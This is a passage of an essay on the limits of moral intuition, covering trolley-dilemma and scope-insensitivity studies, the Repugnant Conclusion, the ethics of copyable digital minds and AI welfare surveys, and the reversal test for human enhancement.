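In both sets of results, people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect, even when nobody pushes anyone. In the newer study, this distinction has about twice the effect of personal force. In the older data, personal force increases objections only when the harm is a means, whereas in the newer data it increases them slightly more when the harm is a side effect. McHugh and colleagues advise caution about that last result, and the stories weren't evenly matched, since one always involved force and another never did.

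One of those stories is another problem for learned aversion. A suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus, and a passenger who is getting off can shove a large man onto him, so that the bomb kills those two instead of the people inside. The movement is much the same as on the footbridge, yet 56% would do it in the version where the man's death was a means, and 72% in the version where it was a side effect. When Railton asked his students about a roommate who had shoved the man onto the bomber, 49% said they would trust the roommate more, while 78% would lose some trust in a roommate who pushed the man off the footbridge. People may be judging what sort of person would act this way, as well as the act itself. In the larger study, trust was correlated with approval, but the design couldn't show which caused which.

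Mikhail's account also leaves a result unexplained. People in Boston and New York, and in all three of Bago's clusters, judged shoving the workman differently from dropping him through a trapdoor. If they judged only aims, side effects and consent, the method shouldn't matter, because Joe's plan is the same and the workman has agreed to neither. So the evidence supports a mixed view, in which people respond both to whether someone is used and to how the killing feels to carry out. None of these experiments varied the victim's consent, so they don't test that part of Mikhail's theory.

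### Which of these features should count

Hardly anyone defends personal force as a moral consideration. Greene imagines a friend calling from the tracks for advice, and notes that it would be odd to reply that it depends on whether he would have to push the man or could use a switch. To the extent that the intuition responds to personal force, it is a mistake by people's own standards.

But it isn't obvious which of their intuitions is mistaken. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, point out that people may be too sensitive to the push or not sensitive enough to the switch. Perhaps killing a man ought to feel terrible however one does it, and the switch hides what the bystander is doing. Greene accepts that the experiments can't show which is true, so he needs his broader argument about unfamiliar problems to conclude that we should distrust the reluctance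 to push.

The distinction between means and side effects is harder to dismiss, because philosophers such as Quinn have given reasons for it. Greene and colleagues suggest, as a subject for further work, that the brain might check plans of action for harm but pay less attention to a death that is a side effect than to one that is a step towards the goal. If so, people are lenient about side effects because they partly overlook them. That would be a reason to distrust the intuition, but Quinn's argument could still be sound.

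### From dilemmas to conduct

Answers to trolley dilemmas are also hard to interpret because saving more lives always requires acting. Dale and Gawronski describe two people who would both pull the lever to save five. If pulling it saved only one person, the first would refuse, but the second would still pull it. In the standard dilemma, both appear to weigh lives, although the second doesn't. Similarly, someone who refuses to push may simply dislike intervening. Gawronski and others therefore compare answers across four kinds of dilemma, which vary in whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act and whether the act does more good than harm. From these answers, they separately estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for inaction.

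Even a well-measured answer to a dilemma may not predict what someone would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that a painful electric shock was about to hit a cage of five mice, and that pressing a button would send it to a cage with one mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation said they would. Participants' answers to written trolley dilemmas didn't predict who would press, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

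Pressing a button to spare mice some pain is much closer to the switch case than to the footbridge, so the experiment can't show whether people would push someone in real life. It does suggest that the hypothetical version overstates people's reluctance to act, which is a reason not to treat survey answers as predictions of behaviour.

Engineers and regulators took an interest in such answers once companies began building self-driving cars. Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare, making about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A German government ethics commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age or other personal features. Respondents' preference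 for sparing the young doesn't show that the commission was wrong, just as the worldwide effect of personal force doesn't show that pushing someone is worse than opening a trapdoor.

De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting driverless dilemmas*, object that these cases are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. A car that detects people in time can usually brake, and one that can't brake or steer can't select whom to hit. A real car also has only uncertain estimates of what is in front of it and what a swerve would do, whereas the survey stipulated who would die. This is a strong objection to using the survey as a specification for cars. Designers still have to decide how to divide small risks among road users, for example when giving a cyclist more room means moving closer to oncoming traffic. The dilemmas are little help with such decisions because they remove the uncertainty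 that makes them difficult.

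## Very large numbers and vast populations

A trolley dilemma puts only a few people at risk. Climate policy affects billions, and if engineers learn to copy digital minds, a single decision might affect trillions. There is good evidence that people's feelings stop growing in proportion to the number affected long before it gets that large.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia what their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire-net covers to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each of the 1,205 respondents read that the covers would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 for all three. This is the best-known example of scope insensitivity, in which concern or willingness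 to pay hardly rises with the number affected.

### What the flat payments measure

Exxon paid for the study after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill because it expected the authorities to use a similar survey to put a price on the damage. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says the company had no influence on the design. The team left out 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to paying at all. The remaining answers varied so widely that the study could have missed a real rise of about $30 in what people would pay between the smallest number of birds and the largest, but not a tenfold rise.

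The wording may also have made the offers more similar. The questionnaires described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the region's waterfowl, so a shopper who thinks in proportions would have seen three tiny losses. Many people do think this way. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) mentions an experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, though this preference weakened when they reflected.

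Even in a perfect survey, offers might rise only slightly with the number of birds, since a household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds would be unlikely to offer $8,000 for 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that respondents are buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which may be worth about the same to them however many birds it helps. Each shopper also saw only one number and had nothing to compare it to. The economist Richard Carson, who defends these surveys, reviewed studies that asked different groups about different amounts and found that in most of them, people offered more for larger benefits.

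The bird study suggests that a large number seen on its own doesn't make people feel much more than a smaller one does. It is weak evidence that people think 200,000 deaths are no worse than 2,000, because hardly anyone would say so if they saw the two numbers together.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that the first death in a disaster affects people strongly and each further death adds less, until they hardly notice the difference between 87 deaths and 88. He calls this psychic numbing. In an experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people received $5 and could donate some of it. They gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

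This "identifiable victim effect" now looks doubtful. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no difference, and their reanalysis of earlier studies suggested that journals had favoured positive results. They used imaginary donations, which may have affected the result. But the original experiment didn't test the effect of numbers alone, because Rokia had a name and a story as well as being only one person, so scope insensitivity could be real even if the identifiable victim effect is not.

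### From ten billion people to three trillion

Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares possible populations, deals with much larger numbers. Suppose a life has a welfare of 0 if it is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 if it is barely worth living, and 100 if it is wonderful. On the total view, the best population is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held something like this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes him as saying that a population should grow until its total happiness, not its average, is as great as possible.

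Ten billion people, each with a welfare level of 100, have a total welfare of one trillion. If 1.1 trillion people each have a welfare level of 1, their total is 1.1 trillion, so the total view ranks their population higher, even though their lives are barely worth living. In 1984 Derek Parfit stated the general point and named it the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however large and happy, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Because other things are equal, *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out, the problem arises for any theory on which welfare matters at all.

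Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, reaches the conclusion without assuming the total view. Adapted to ten billion people, his argument compares three worlds:

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, and 2.99 trillion others at 0.5 | 2.505 trillion | 0.835 |
| Z | The same 3 trillion people as in A+, all at 1 | 3 trillion | 1 |

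The argument needs three premises:

- A world is better if everyone in it gains and extra people with lives worth living exist too. This makes A+ better than A.
- If two worlds contain the same people, the one with more welfare in total, more on average and a more equal distribution is better. This makes Z better than A+.
- If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

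Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one of these. Giving up the third leaves a person open to a well-known form of exploitation. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money.

Those who judge worlds by average welfare reject the first premise. But starting from world A, they must say it is better to add a million miserable people at −10 than ten billion people at 1, because the million would lower the average only to 99.99, while the ten billion would roughly halve it. Others hold that a life improves the world only if it is above some critical level, such as 10. The philosopher John Broome argues that lives below that level must then make the world worse. If so, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be worse than a world full of people in torment.

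The total view also has a worse implication, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A world with a billion people in torment at −100 and 1.2 trillion people at 1 has a total of 1.1 trillion, so it ranks above world A. Ajantaival (2022), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, argues that we can avoid this conclusion by counting only the reduction of bad things. On such a view, though, happiness alone can never make a world better than an empty one.

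### Whether anyone can imagine a trillion people

Most philosophers still judge Z to be worse than A. Broome, Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö think this reaction is weak evidence. Discussing tens of billions of people, Broome says "these numbers are beyond intuition" and compares the problem to building bridges. Early builders could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood all their lives, but engineers needed a theory to build steel bridges across wide rivers.

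According to Huemer, the error would arise because people's feelings about an imagined world respond strongly to how well its inhabitants are doing and hardly at all to how many there are. Z's supposed advantage is its population, so people would prefer A whether or not numbers matter morally, which makes his explanation a local debunking argument.

Huemer suspects other errors as well. People may be asking themselves which world they would rather live in. They are also bad at adding up small quantities. If someone could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but Huemer expects most people to guess less than a hundred feet. It is also hard to picture a life barely worth living without picturing a bad one. Tännsjö suggests that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living.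 If so, lives in Z would be similar to theirs. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that this claim about privileged people is controversial.

Huemer also changes the example. Some people feel that no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy. He concludes that the first judgement came from the difficulty of imagining a long enough period of mild pleasure. This resembles the solar-panel experiment but is less decisive, because a second of ecstasy may be too short to be worth much.

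Mogensen (2022) argues in *Against Large Number Scepticism* that none of the evidence justifies setting aside intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion. He considers surveys of willingness to pay, people's declining sensitivity to additional deaths, the limits of the brain's number systems and research on single victims. The surveys, at least, are compatible with his view, since they measure what people offer to pay for one cause at a time, while philosophers compare two populations directly.

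Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, grants that nobody can imagine very large numbers and asks what people would think if they could. He compares two years of excruciating torture with mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. Many people feel that no number of hangnail pains could be worse than the torture. Pummer asks them to start with numbers they can imagine. The torture seems worse than four years' worth of hangnail pains, and worse than eight, sixteen, and so on up to 128 years' worth. If some larger number would change their minds, he argues, they should become a little less confident as the numbers grow. Many don't, so they have reason to think they would give the same answer for any number. He thinks most of this applies to the Repugnant Conclusion too.

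The folded paper shows the flaw in this. People are sure that the stack is less than a hundred feet thick after five folds, and just as sure after ten, but the twenty-first fold takes it past a hundred feet. Numbness to large numbers would also keep people's confidence steady. Pummer suggests that people can arguably imagine tens of thousands of others, as football fans do in a crowded stadium, but the amount the shoppers offered hardly changed between 2,000 birds and 20,000.

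A better reply is that the intuition survives when the numbers are small. Huemer's argument also works if we start with ten people at welfare 100, raise them to 101, add 990 people at 1, and then give all thousand a welfare of 3. Many schools have a thousand pupils, so anyone who still thinks the ten wonderful lives are better can't be making that judgement because a trillion is hard to picture. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson blames the intuition on extreme trade-offs instead of large numbers, which might cover this case. But he then has to explain why people's judgements about such trade-offs are so consistent.

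Intuitions about vast populations may be consistent, because people care about the quality of lives and think that no number of poor ones can replace the best. Parfit came to prefer a similar view, that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if the loss brings great benefits. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so it is hard to see where an unbridgeable gap could be. His objection counts against a sharp cut-off, but it doesn't show that people who care about quality are making a mistake about numbers.

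### How people without a theory judge populations

Caviola and colleagues put questions like these to 5,776 people in nine online experiments. Nearly all the participants were American, and few are likely to have studied population ethics. In two of the experiments, participants thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. Many philosophers instead find it intuitive that creating happy people is neutral.

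In the experiment closest to Parfit's problem, participants compared 1,000 people at welfare level 100 with a larger population at a lower level. They rated the pair on a scale from 1 (the 1,000 were definitely better) to 7 (the larger population was definitely better), with 4 meaning that the two were equally good. The researchers asked some participants to answer quickly from gut feeling and others to think long and hard.

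| Larger population | Average rating, quick answers | Average rating, reflective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants cared about both average and total welfare. But increasing the population from 100,000 to a billion raised the average quick answer by only 0.2. This could be scope insensitivity, or participants may have thought that no number of people could make up for a welfare as low as 50. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't test the Repugnant Conclusion itself, since a life at 50 is far better than one barely worth living.

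Another experiment suggests that people do respond to differences between very large numbers. Participants preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. If participants had been insensitive to large numbers, both preferences should have weakened towards indifference. Some participants mentioned overcrowding, although the scenario ruled it out and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't accept this. Worrying about overcrowding would be reasonable on Earth, but it was a mistake in this scenario.

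Participants compared a world of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a world containing the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, they leaned towards the second world, which has twice as many people in agony but slightly less suffering per person. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms about creating unhappy people who would suffer a little less than those already there, participants said it was bad. Of those asked about unhappy populations, 35% contradicted themselves in this way. At least one of their answers must have been wrong by their own standards, and it is hard to think of anyone the extra suffering would help.

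Reflection moved people only a little towards the total view. Even those who reflected carefully still preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50, and in the experiment on adding people to an unhappy world, the change was too small to be sure of. Reflection may have had this effect partly because totals take an extra step to work out. In another experiment, only 47% of participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 have the same total. But being able to work out which total is larger doesn't settle whether the total is what matters.

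The experiment in the table also lends some support to Huemer's worry about low-quality lives. Of the 622 participants, 96 thought that someone at level 0 would feel extremely unhappy, though the instructions called it neutral. The researchers excluded them, but philosophers who consult their own intuitions have no such check. Reinstein, whose organisation, the Unjournal, commissioned two expert evaluations of the research, called it a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be confident about what people in general think.

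### A clear failure that leaves the theories standing

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a recent theoretical paper, suggests why any limited mind would struggle with numbers this large. It models a trade-off between how many beings an agent considers separately and how far it can reason about what happens to them. The agent can save effort by grouping beings together, but then it has to treat everyone in a group alike. A person does roughly this when she imagines three trillion people as a single grey crowd. The model is not evidence that people work this way, and it would apply to minds with any evolutionary history.

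Even without an agreed explanation, scope insensitivity is probably the clearest case of a moral response that fails outside its usual range. Nearly everyone agrees that more bird deaths are worse, and they can see that their feelings don't increase to match. People disagree about the standard for judging whether the students were wrong to pity Nao, or whether it is wrong to refuse to push a man off a footbridge.

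Correcting the failure wouldn't settle which theory of population is right, since the theories agree about most everyday choices and disagree only in extreme ones. Someone who could picture three trillion people as vividly as her own family would only become surer of the view she already held. On the total view, each life at 1 adds 1 to the value of the world, so if she accepts that view, she will count Z as worth three trillion and prefer it to A. With a critical level of 10, each of those lives subtracts 9, so if she accepts that level, she will count Z as worth minus 27 trillion and be horrified by it.

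## Digital minds

Even a single mind running on a computer, whether an AI system or a copy of a human brain, would strain moral intuition. People judge who matters morally, and what they owe to others, by relying on regularities that have held for everyone they have ever met. Each body has one mind. Each person lives one life, at the same speed as everyone else, and death is permanent. People who scream are usually in pain, and people who ask for something usually want it for reasons of their own.

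Software could break all of these regularities. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a being that is one individual on Monday, copies itself into a thousand on Tuesday, and merges back into one on Wednesday with all their memories. Even ordinary chatbots don't fit the rule of one mind to a body. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that a single AI model on a single cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. The number of candidate minds there would be one or a hundred, depending on whether we count models or friends. Shiller counts friends, and he estimates there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. But he defines them by traits that outsiders can observe, such as consistent goals and a stable personality,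 so many of them might feel nothing.

Death would become less clear too. When a person begs not to die, everyone knows what is at stake, but a program switched off today could resume a century later exactly where it stopped. In *New in Draft*, a post about a later paper, Schwitzgebel considers Shriya-2, a duplicate of Shriya-1. If Shriya-2 died the day after the copying, the loss would seem much smaller than an ordinary death. It would seem greater if the two had become very different people, with Shriya-2 at home raising an AI infant while Shriya-1 worked late at the lab. Either death remains all-or-nothing and loses much of its moral importance, or it keeps its importance and comes in degrees.

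Any rule that mentions time would work differently for minds that run at different speeds. A mind that lived through a thousand years in a day, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, would experience a night in a police cell as centuries. Adjustable desires would make it harder to find out what is good for someone by asking. If a human gardener says she loves her job, that is good evidence that it suits her, but a digital gardener might say so only because its manufacturer wanted one that never complained.

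### Everyday physics and everyday ethics

Schwitzgebel argues that ethics could fail for digital minds, just as a physics developed for middle-sized objects at "rural speeds" fails for atoms and galaxies. Similarly, medical knowledge based on mammals might be useless for treating an alien. Humans developed their ethics within a single language-using species whose members have one body each, so it would not be surprising if it worked badly for other kinds of beings.

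The comparison with Newtonian physics is a fair warning, but physicists know much more about where their old theory fails. Someone who ignores relativity misjudges the rate of a moving clock by about four parts in a thousand trillion at 100 kilometres an hour, and by a factor of two at 87% of the speed of light. Nobody has a formula for how far moral intuitions err in unfamiliar cases. The comparison still suggests that a new rule for digital minds ought to give the familiar answers for beings who can't copy themselves, just as relativity agrees with the older physics at low speeds.

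### A thousand copies before an election

Suppose Ruth, a digital person, lives in a town with 3,000 voters. Her candidate for mayor is going to lose by 1,700 votes to 1,300, so the night before the election she makes a thousand copies of herself. Every copy is conscious and remembers Ruth's whole life.

If each copy can vote, the candidate wins by 2,300 to 1,700, and future elections will go to whoever can afford the most computers. If all 1,001 Ruths share one vote, the copying gains her nothing. That seems fair the next morning, when they still agree about everything. But if 200 of them never merge back, as in one of Schwitzgebel's variations, and ten years later have different jobs, friends and political opinions, they would still have only about a fifth of one vote between them.

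The town could make copies wait eighteen years to vote, as children do. But a copy who lived a thousand years a day would get through eighteen years in 26 minutes. If officials went by the calendar instead, she would wait for more than six million years of her own time.

If the town divides $3 million a month equally among the same 3,000 people, each receives $1,000. Giving Ruth's 1,000 copies full shares too would reduce each share to $750, and if she made a million copies, it would be about $3. If Ruth and her 1,000 copies split her share instead, each would get about $1. Any who couldn't live on that would have to merge with the others. Schwitzgebel thinks this might resemble a death sentence for a copy who wants a life of her own.

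Copying also makes it hard to decide who deserves punishment. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* starts from the common belief that people who culpably do something very wrong deserve punishment, even when punishing them would benefit nobody. Suppose Ruth committed a serious fraud a week before making a thousand copies of herself, and the usual sentence is a year in prison. Every copy remembers the fraud and has the character that led to it. If the original and her copies each deserve a year, they will serve 1,001 years in total for one fraud. If they divide one year equally, each will serve less than nine hours. If only the original deserves punishment, the copies will go free even though they are exactly like her.

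These principles also conflict with one another. If the copies are new people, each has a claim to a vote and an income, but none of them committed Ruth's fraud. If each of them is still Ruth, they are all guilty, but Ruth is entitled to only one vote and one income. The conflict never arises for ordinary people, because someone who commits fraud and later votes has the same body and is plainly the same person.

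The philosopher Jacob Ross argues that nobody can make sense of such divisions without rejecting basic intuitions of everyday ethics. Noonan disagrees in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*. One theory in dispute is David Lewis's, which holds that people who separate at a division existed all along and shared everything until then. All 1,001 Ruths would then be guilty, since all of them were there. The theory is little help to the election officials, though, because it also implies that 1,001 people had been sharing one vote for years without knowing it.

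A more practical approach is to ask what humans would do if they could copy themselves too. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that countries would change their constitutions to stop people from creating voters, perhaps by making them share their votes with their copies. Some of Levine and colleagues' participants asked what would happen if everyone felt free to use the fishing hook, and anyone who asks the same about what Ruth did will probably reach a similar answer. So people can find a sensible rule for election day that changes nothing for those who have only one body, but it still leaves 200 independent women with a fifth of a vote.

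### Minds that gain more from resources than people do

Ruth's copies pose a problem because there are so many of them. Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-beneficiaries", minds that could get far more well-being than any human from the same resources. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them.

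Digital minds might need much less energy than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might have desires that are almost impossible to frustrate, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom argue on evolutionary grounds that they might also feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproductive success per second. Selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer designing a mind from scratch would have no reason to keep that imbalance.

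On a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over everything to super-beneficiaries, and die out if they are no longer useful. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. If a state paid the same basic income to every mind, human or digital, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live. If it paid according to how much each mind would benefit, most of the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to run.

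Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total welfare loses almost nothing by accepting this. Humans could also do very well, because digital minds might make the economy many orders of magnitude larger. People horrified by a 0.01% share may be picturing 0.01% of today's economy.

It is less clear what would stop the majority from taking the last 0.01%. One suggestion is to design most digital minds to want to keep the bargain, but then their agreement would be designed in, like the digital gardener's love of gardening. Shulman and Bostrom recognize this problem, and answer that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can default to leaving a child's genes alone.

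The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper conflates one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so collectively. People's intuitions about the two cases differ. A billion digital minds with ordinary needs would have much the same claim as a billion poor people, and hardly anyone finds that claim monstrous. A single being entitled to a billion people's share is much harder to accept, but nobody has experienced joys a billion times greater than their own, and feelings about very large quantities are a poor guide.

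### What surveys show

Most people's views of digital minds are less exotic. The longest series of data comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which five nationally representative samples of Americans each answered 86 questions between 2021 and 2026. The latest sample, in November 2026, had 1,344 adults. The first three rows of the table come from *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026), and the last row comes from *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026).

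| Share of Americans who | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| think sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| think some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| think sentient AIs will be harmful to humans | 69% | 82% |

In 2026, as Gault reports, 37% would include such AIs in humanity's "moral circle" and 31% would grant AI legal rights.

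The survey also asked about particular kinds of AI. Average concern was highest for exact digital copies of human brains and lowest for characters in video games, so likeness to humans matters. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) describes similar results with robots. People were less willing to sacrifice a humanlike robot than a mechanical one, and thought it worse to harm a humanoid robot than one shaped like an animal. But a copied brain has no face, so appearance can't be the whole explanation. Respondents may have thought, reasonably, that an exact copy of a brain would keep whatever makes the original conscious.

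The decline in concern is also hard to explain by appearances. Chatbots became fluent after 2021, and at first more people saw AI as having feelings, but by 2026 that belief had fallen back to its old level. Fear may be a better explanation. If an AI is dangerous, that is a good reason not to give it power, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the AI can suffer, so people who care less about its suffering because they fear it are probably making a mistake by their own standards. The survey can't show that fear caused the decline. Its lead researcher, Janet Pauketat, says people react as if sentient AIs were already here, so some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

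Online experiments may understate concern for AI. Sentience Institute found that participants recruited through the website Prolific cared less about AI than a nationally representative sample did, even after adjusting for demographic differences.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The public's median estimate was 5% for 2024 and 60% for 2100, while the researchers' was 1% and 70%. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book, but most researchers disagreed. The public may be treating skilled performance as a sign of feeling, which has been a safe inference about people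 but may not be about machines.

### Two opposite errors

People could grant moral status to systems that only display the familiar cues. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that patrols a shopping mall. It greets a shopper by name and asks about a shirt she bought, and when someone hits it, it cowers and calls for help. Engineers could have built such a robot with 2023 technology. He assumes it would be no more conscious than a desktop computer, but he expects some shoppers to believe that it suffers. If they gave such robots the same moral status as humans, they would have to save six robots from a fire before saving five people.

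In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's chief executive for AI, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) says that experts widely agree that current chatbots aren't conscious, or at least that the evidence is inconclusive. It leaves open whether people who think otherwise are irrational. These people include eminent scientists such as the biologist Richard Dawkins, who suggested in an article discussed in ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) that the chatbot Claude may be conscious.

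People could also deny moral status to minds that lack the cues, and this error would be harder to notice. A mind with no face or voice that did nothing but sort invoices could be miserable without anyone pitying it. Schwitzgebel takes both dangers seriously. To illustrate this one, he imagines an AI that costs $10 a month to run and has a 15% chance of being a person. Deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription, he argues, would be morally similar to exposing a human being to a 15% risk of death for the same reason. If companies created and deleted millions of such systems, and they turned out to be persons, he thinks it could be the worst thing any society has ever done.

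Philosophers such as Jonathan Birch and Thomas Metzinger also argue for precautions wherever there is a realistic possibility of experience. Most people seem to want more certainty. Respondents surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues said they would need, on average, to be about 60% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. That is a strange threshold for preventing serious harm, since rescuers keep digging through rubble when the chance of finding a survivor is much lower.

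Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise of giving each robot of uncertain moral status 15% of a human being's weight. Under that rule, rescuers would save five humans from a fire rather than six robots, but they would save 34 robots rather than the five humans. He objects that this would make the robots second-class citizens if they are persons and sacrifice people for machines if they aren't. He and Mara Garza propose that nobody build an AI whose status is unclear. That would avoid both errors, but it could rule out some of the most advanced systems, and it would work only if companies and governments everywhere complied.

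This does not necessarily count against moral intuition itself. Someone who pities the mall robot is applying a sound principle, that suffering matters, to a robot that does not suffer. Schwitzgebel himself says that whether an AI's personhood is debatable depends on what the people judging it know, and that others might know the answer. On this view, once people have a science of consciousness, their moral intuitions will work properly.

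This reply is largely right about the robot. But some theories of consciousness imply that fundamental particles are conscious, while others leave doubt about whether dogs are. People will therefore have to make many decisions before the science is settled, and faces and voices will influence those decisions. Knowing the facts may not remove the feelings either. The volunteers who smacked a toy baby against a table showed signs of stress even though they knew it was a toy.

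Some difficulties would remain even if people knew exactly what every machine felt. Humans seem to surpass other animals in depth of feeling, reasoning ability and achievement, so nobody has had to decide which matters most. An AI that reasoned as well as a person but felt almost nothing would force people to choose. The people in Ruth's town know that every copy is conscious, because the example stipulates it, but they still don't know how many votes to count.

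## Radical enhancement of human beings

People may one day alter the human mind through enhancement, which means improving people beyond what good health requires. Some students already use classmates' stimulants to concentrate in exams. More radical proposals would give people greater intelligence than anyone alive has, lives lasting centuries, permanently better moods, or a new existence inside a computer.

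Many people recoil from radical enhancement. They may sense that humans would lose something valuable, or they may dislike what is unfamiliar. They can't tell which by examining the feeling, because either could produce the same conviction that the change is wrong.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check whether opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things as they are. They suspect that much of it does. As evidence that the bias is common, they cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable power than the other. Each customer chose between six combinations of reliability and price. In both groups, about 60% chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

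*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino et al., 2014) suggests several other biases that could lead people to oppose enhancement, including scope insensitivity and a preference for what is natural. The article is theoretical and extrapolates from findings about other kinds of decisions, so it doesn't test whether these biases have that effect.

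The reversal test works for anything that can rise or fall by degrees. Suppose a woman thinks raising everyone's intelligence would make the world worse, even if the method were medically safe.

1. Ask her whether lowering everyone's intelligence would make the world better.
2. If she thinks that would make it worse too, she must believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
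3. Ask her why the present level should be the best one in its neighbourhood.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

It would be a coincidence if human intelligence were at a local optimum, where a small increase and a small decrease would both make things worse. Most levels of intelligence are probably like most points on a hilly road, which have higher ground in one direction.

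The burden of proof falls only on people who think that raising a trait and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall. It doesn't fall on those who would welcome a decrease, or on those who object that enhancement violates a right, whatever its consequences. If people who bear the burden don't give a reason for their view, that doesn't prove them wrong, but it gives others grounds for suspicion.

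Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes meet this burden. One way is to point to transition costs. If everyone grew four inches taller, they would need new clothes, cars and buildings and would gain very little, so it makes sense to leave height alone. Cleverer children would need new school curricula, but schools rewrite those anyway, and the benefits would be permanent. People can also appeal to risk, but they must then show that the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. A cleverer population might invent worse weapons, but it might also cure more diseases.

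The fairness objection is harder to dismiss. To the worry that only the rich could afford enhancement, they would reply by asking whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say yes. But Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that this reply doesn't work for people of average welfare, because making such a person better or worse off would increase inequality.

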